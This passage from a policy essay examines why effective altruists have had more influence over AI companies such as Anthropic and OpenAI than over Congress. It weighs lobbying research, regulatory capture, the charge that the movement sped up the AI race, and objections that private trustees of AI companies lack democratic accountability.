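OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023, but in that case the staff used their power against the EA-affiliated directors. Scarce expertise gives employees bargaining power whatever they believe, but they lose it when they leave one at a time, as OpenAI's safety researchers did. Belfield expected a growing supply of graduates to weaken employees' bargaining power. More recently, AI has started doing more of the research, so companies may eventually care less if a researcher resigns.

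For governments, Belfield uses five conditions that the political scientist Mai'a Cross identified. Experts are more persuasive when (1) the issue is uncertain and prominent, (2) they have access to decision-makers, (3) they have respected data and aims that suit the institution, (4) officials are still at an early or technical stage, and (5) they are more credible and united than their rivals. Most of these conditions held for Biden's 2023 order. By late 2026 the White House was hostile, super PACs were fighting over AI, and safety groups were attacking Anthropic's draft bill. Belfield had predicted that experts' influence would narrow as AI became more political. He was right about access to the White House, although public alarm has since helped some of the same ideas gain influence by another route.

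The movement's habits may also suit companies better than legislatures. Researchers worried about AI built much of their field outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Legislators have to rely more on credentials because they can't test an idea from a web forum on their own models, as a company can. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises concerns about the field's dependence on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to challenge it, which would also help legislators.

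### Being there at the start

Effective altruists were able to help found Anthropic, whereas Congress was established long before their movement began. People with ties to effective altruism chose Anthropic's legal form and many of its first employees, and the founders still hold most of the votes. This best explains why effective altruism has more influence at Anthropic than at Meta or xAI.

This explanation works less well for OpenAI. Fear of AI was also part of the reason for creating it; The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts that Elon Musk helped to start the company in 2015 to guard against the danger. OpenAI then needed Microsoft's billions, and its employees acquired equity that would be worth a great deal if the company kept growing. An early advantage seems to last only while the people who had it keep control. Even at Anthropic, where those people are still in control, they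 gave up their promise to pause when keeping that promise threatened to become very expensive.

A company can also use EA-affiliated ideas without having EA-affiliated founders. Most leading developers have published safety policies, partly because governments asked them to, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though few of its leaders were effective altruists. Written policies are easy to copy, but once other companies had copied them, the movement had little say over what those companies included or how strictly they applied them.

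### Organised opponents and public support

In politics the movement also faces opponents with a lot of money. But resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure in lobbying on the 98 Washington issues that Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, mainly because of a strong bias towards leaving things as they were.

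The movement's failures in Congress are fairly ordinary by that standard, since AI companies have failed there too. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* described executives' grand proposals as unlikely to go anywhere, and noted that attempts to override state laws had repeatedly failed despite the industry's allies in the White House. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was concentrating on the states because it had a better chance there. Effective altruists have also had most of their legislative success in the states.

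Some groups may have more influence than others even if spending by all sides cancels out. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a small, entrenched set of interest groups affects which policies pass, and that past success helps keep those groups at the top. AI safety groups are too new to be among them. They did best against the moratorium on state AI laws, when state officials, trade unions and the music business were on their side.

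Public attention can weaken even entrenched interests. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, found that the more the public cares about an issue, the less power business has over its rules. According to American Affairs, a study by Mark Smith of more than 2,000 issues found that the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

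Effective altruists also worked at first through advisers and drafts that few people saw. Public attention has hurt that method, but it has hurt the companies too. A company can adopt a safety policy that most people have never heard of, whereas a member of Congress needs to believe that voters will care about the policy. Until autumn 2026, most Americans said they wanted AI to slow down but ranked AI well below other issues.

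Attention still may not produce a law. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided on AI even within their own parties. In September 2026, Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill meant to protect people from the energy costs of data centres because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Companies that lose in public can also recover ground by lobbying over the details of policy. In *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, Culpepper finds that low-profile lobbying is still "alive and well". The choice of auditors under the White House accord is the sort of detail he has in mind, because it matters to companies but interests almost no one else.

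### Commercial pressure

Some sceptics would say that there is little difference to explain, because effective altruists never had much power in companies either. On this view, companies adopt safety measures that cost little or are good for business, and drop them when they become expensive. Microsoft's job offers helped to defeat OpenAI's board, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of competition. A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic to sell to businesses and recruit researchers, so it would have reason to look careful even without EA's influence.

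This is mostly right about the largest decisions, but companies under similar pressure have behaved differently. Anthropic risked its Pentagon contract and later postponed a training run, while Meta and xAI have announced no comparable delay. EA donors also paid for much of the work of deciding what a safety test should contain, before customers or governments asked for one. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at an EA conference that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously", as Khaleej Times reported. He exaggerates, since others had worried about AI long before. More plausibly, commercial pressure limits how cautious a company can be, and EA has influenced what some companies do within that limit.

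### Speeding up the race

A more damaging criticism is that EA's influence was real and made things worse. An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, credits effective altruists with foreseeing AI's rapid progress, but says they increased competition by helping to start more companies and probably sped up that progress.

Some of their safety research had the same effect. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published a method meant to make AI do what people intended, by training it on people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred. The method also made language models much easier to use, and therefore to sell. Karen Hao reports that GPT-3, which Amodei's team built, persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into such models.

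Anthropic then became a serious competitor. Dustin Moskovitz got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees have since said this was never an explicit commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier.

Amodei's defenders can say that others would have built these models anyway, though Hao's evidence suggests that this would have taken longer. A better defence is that researchers need powerful models to study their dangers, and that a company can set standards for others only if they need to compete with it. And if Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, losing time then mattered less than losing the same amount now would. This argument is plausible, though it suits Amodei, who helped to build the models. The critics are probably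 right that EA-affiliated people made AI arrive sooner. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the safety work achieves, and so far that work lags behind the models.

### Rules that suit large companies

Deborah Raji's worry that licensing would protect large companies is part of a wider argument about regulatory capture, which can happen without corruption. Lawmakers know that they don't understand AI, so they ask people who do, and most of those people work for companies with an interest in the answer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast-moving technology, companies' superior information and their concentrated resources make AI regulation especially prone to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as one reason not to have a central government regulator.

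OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked Scott Wiener to weaken it, which suggests that strict rules do not greatly benefit large companies. The New York law covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Thresholds based on computing or revenue may cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper and revenues grow, but legislators can raise them.

Large companies have more to gain from a weak national law that overrides stronger state ones and lets them choose their own auditors. EA-affiliated groups were among the first to make roughly this complaint about Anthropic's draft bill. Private governance doesn't avoid the problem, because auditors have a reason to please clients who can leave.

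### Who has captured whom

AI companies may have captured the effective altruism movement, rather than the movement capturing them. Anthropic offers effective altruists good jobs and has made some of them very rich, and many EA charities now hope for donations from its employees.

The movement's ideas may be convenient for companies too. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that AI companies lose nothing by worrying about superintelligence, because their profits are safe if the technology stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. In their view, companies can therefore pay for research on extinction and appear responsible while avoiding blame for the harm they already do.

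Their argument fits a company that only funds research, but it fits less well when fear of losing control leads a company to postpone a product, as it did at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. They also thought the movement's ideas suited the politics of the Trump administration, which has since treated EA as an enemy. But they have a point that the movement has directed attention and money to catastrophic risks on a scale that people working on discrimination or surveillance can't match.

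Some groups in the movement criticise Anthropic loudly, which is the best evidence against the accusation of capture. The Center for AI Safety called the company unsafe the day before its shares began trading, and Encode AI's general counsel attacked Anthropic's bill within days of the leak. Such groups will find it harder to stay independent from 2027, when Anthropic's employees will be able to give away most of their stock. If groups that accept the money criticise the company as sharply as before, the accusation will look weak.

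Silence about Anthropic would be harder to interpret, because someone might keep quiet to avoid upsetting a friend or a future employer, even if no donor had asked them to. In the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, the same networks advise people on careers, debate their research and help them find work.

### Private power over a public question

The democratic objection would hold even if effective altruists were right about everything. If AI could kill billions of people, it is strange that a few founders and trustees whom the public did not choose have so much say over it. Anthropic's trustees pick their own successors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the directors will also serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder. These rules protect the company's mission from investors, but they give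 the public no way to remove trustees or directors.

The New Republic argues that the movement's reasoning encourages this, because people who think they can calculate what does the most good are liable to defer to a chosen elite and to excuse concentrated wealth and power as means to a better future. It accepts that many adherents are humbler. The Economist raises a similar concern about effective altruists in Silicon Valley who believe that only they can be trusted with AI. It points out that a small group of people could pursue a single, wrong objective, just as they fear a machine might.

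Unaccountable private control of AI companies is a wider problem than EA, since somebody will control these companies privately in any case and other founders and investors are no more accountable. A stronger defense of EA is that EA-affiliated groups have spent years asking legislatures to take some of these decisions away from companies. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no company or state could manage the risks alone, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

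A poll showing public support for slowing AI does not authorise a trustee to pursue that aim on voters' behalf either. Müller and Spielkamp observe that preventing extinction sounds neutral because nobody is in favour of extinction. But people disagree about how much growth or medical progress to give up for a small reduction in the risk, and about who should bear the losses, and these are political choices.

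The objection is most serious where people hid what they were doing, as when a RAND scientist asked colleagues to keep a licensing plan off the public internet, or when donors paid for campaigns through a nonprofit that did not name them. Disclosure would answer part of the objection. The objection is much weaker against a bill that legislators can read, amend and reject. Having to persuade 279 people is slow, but it would give a federal law a legitimacy that no company's safety policy has.
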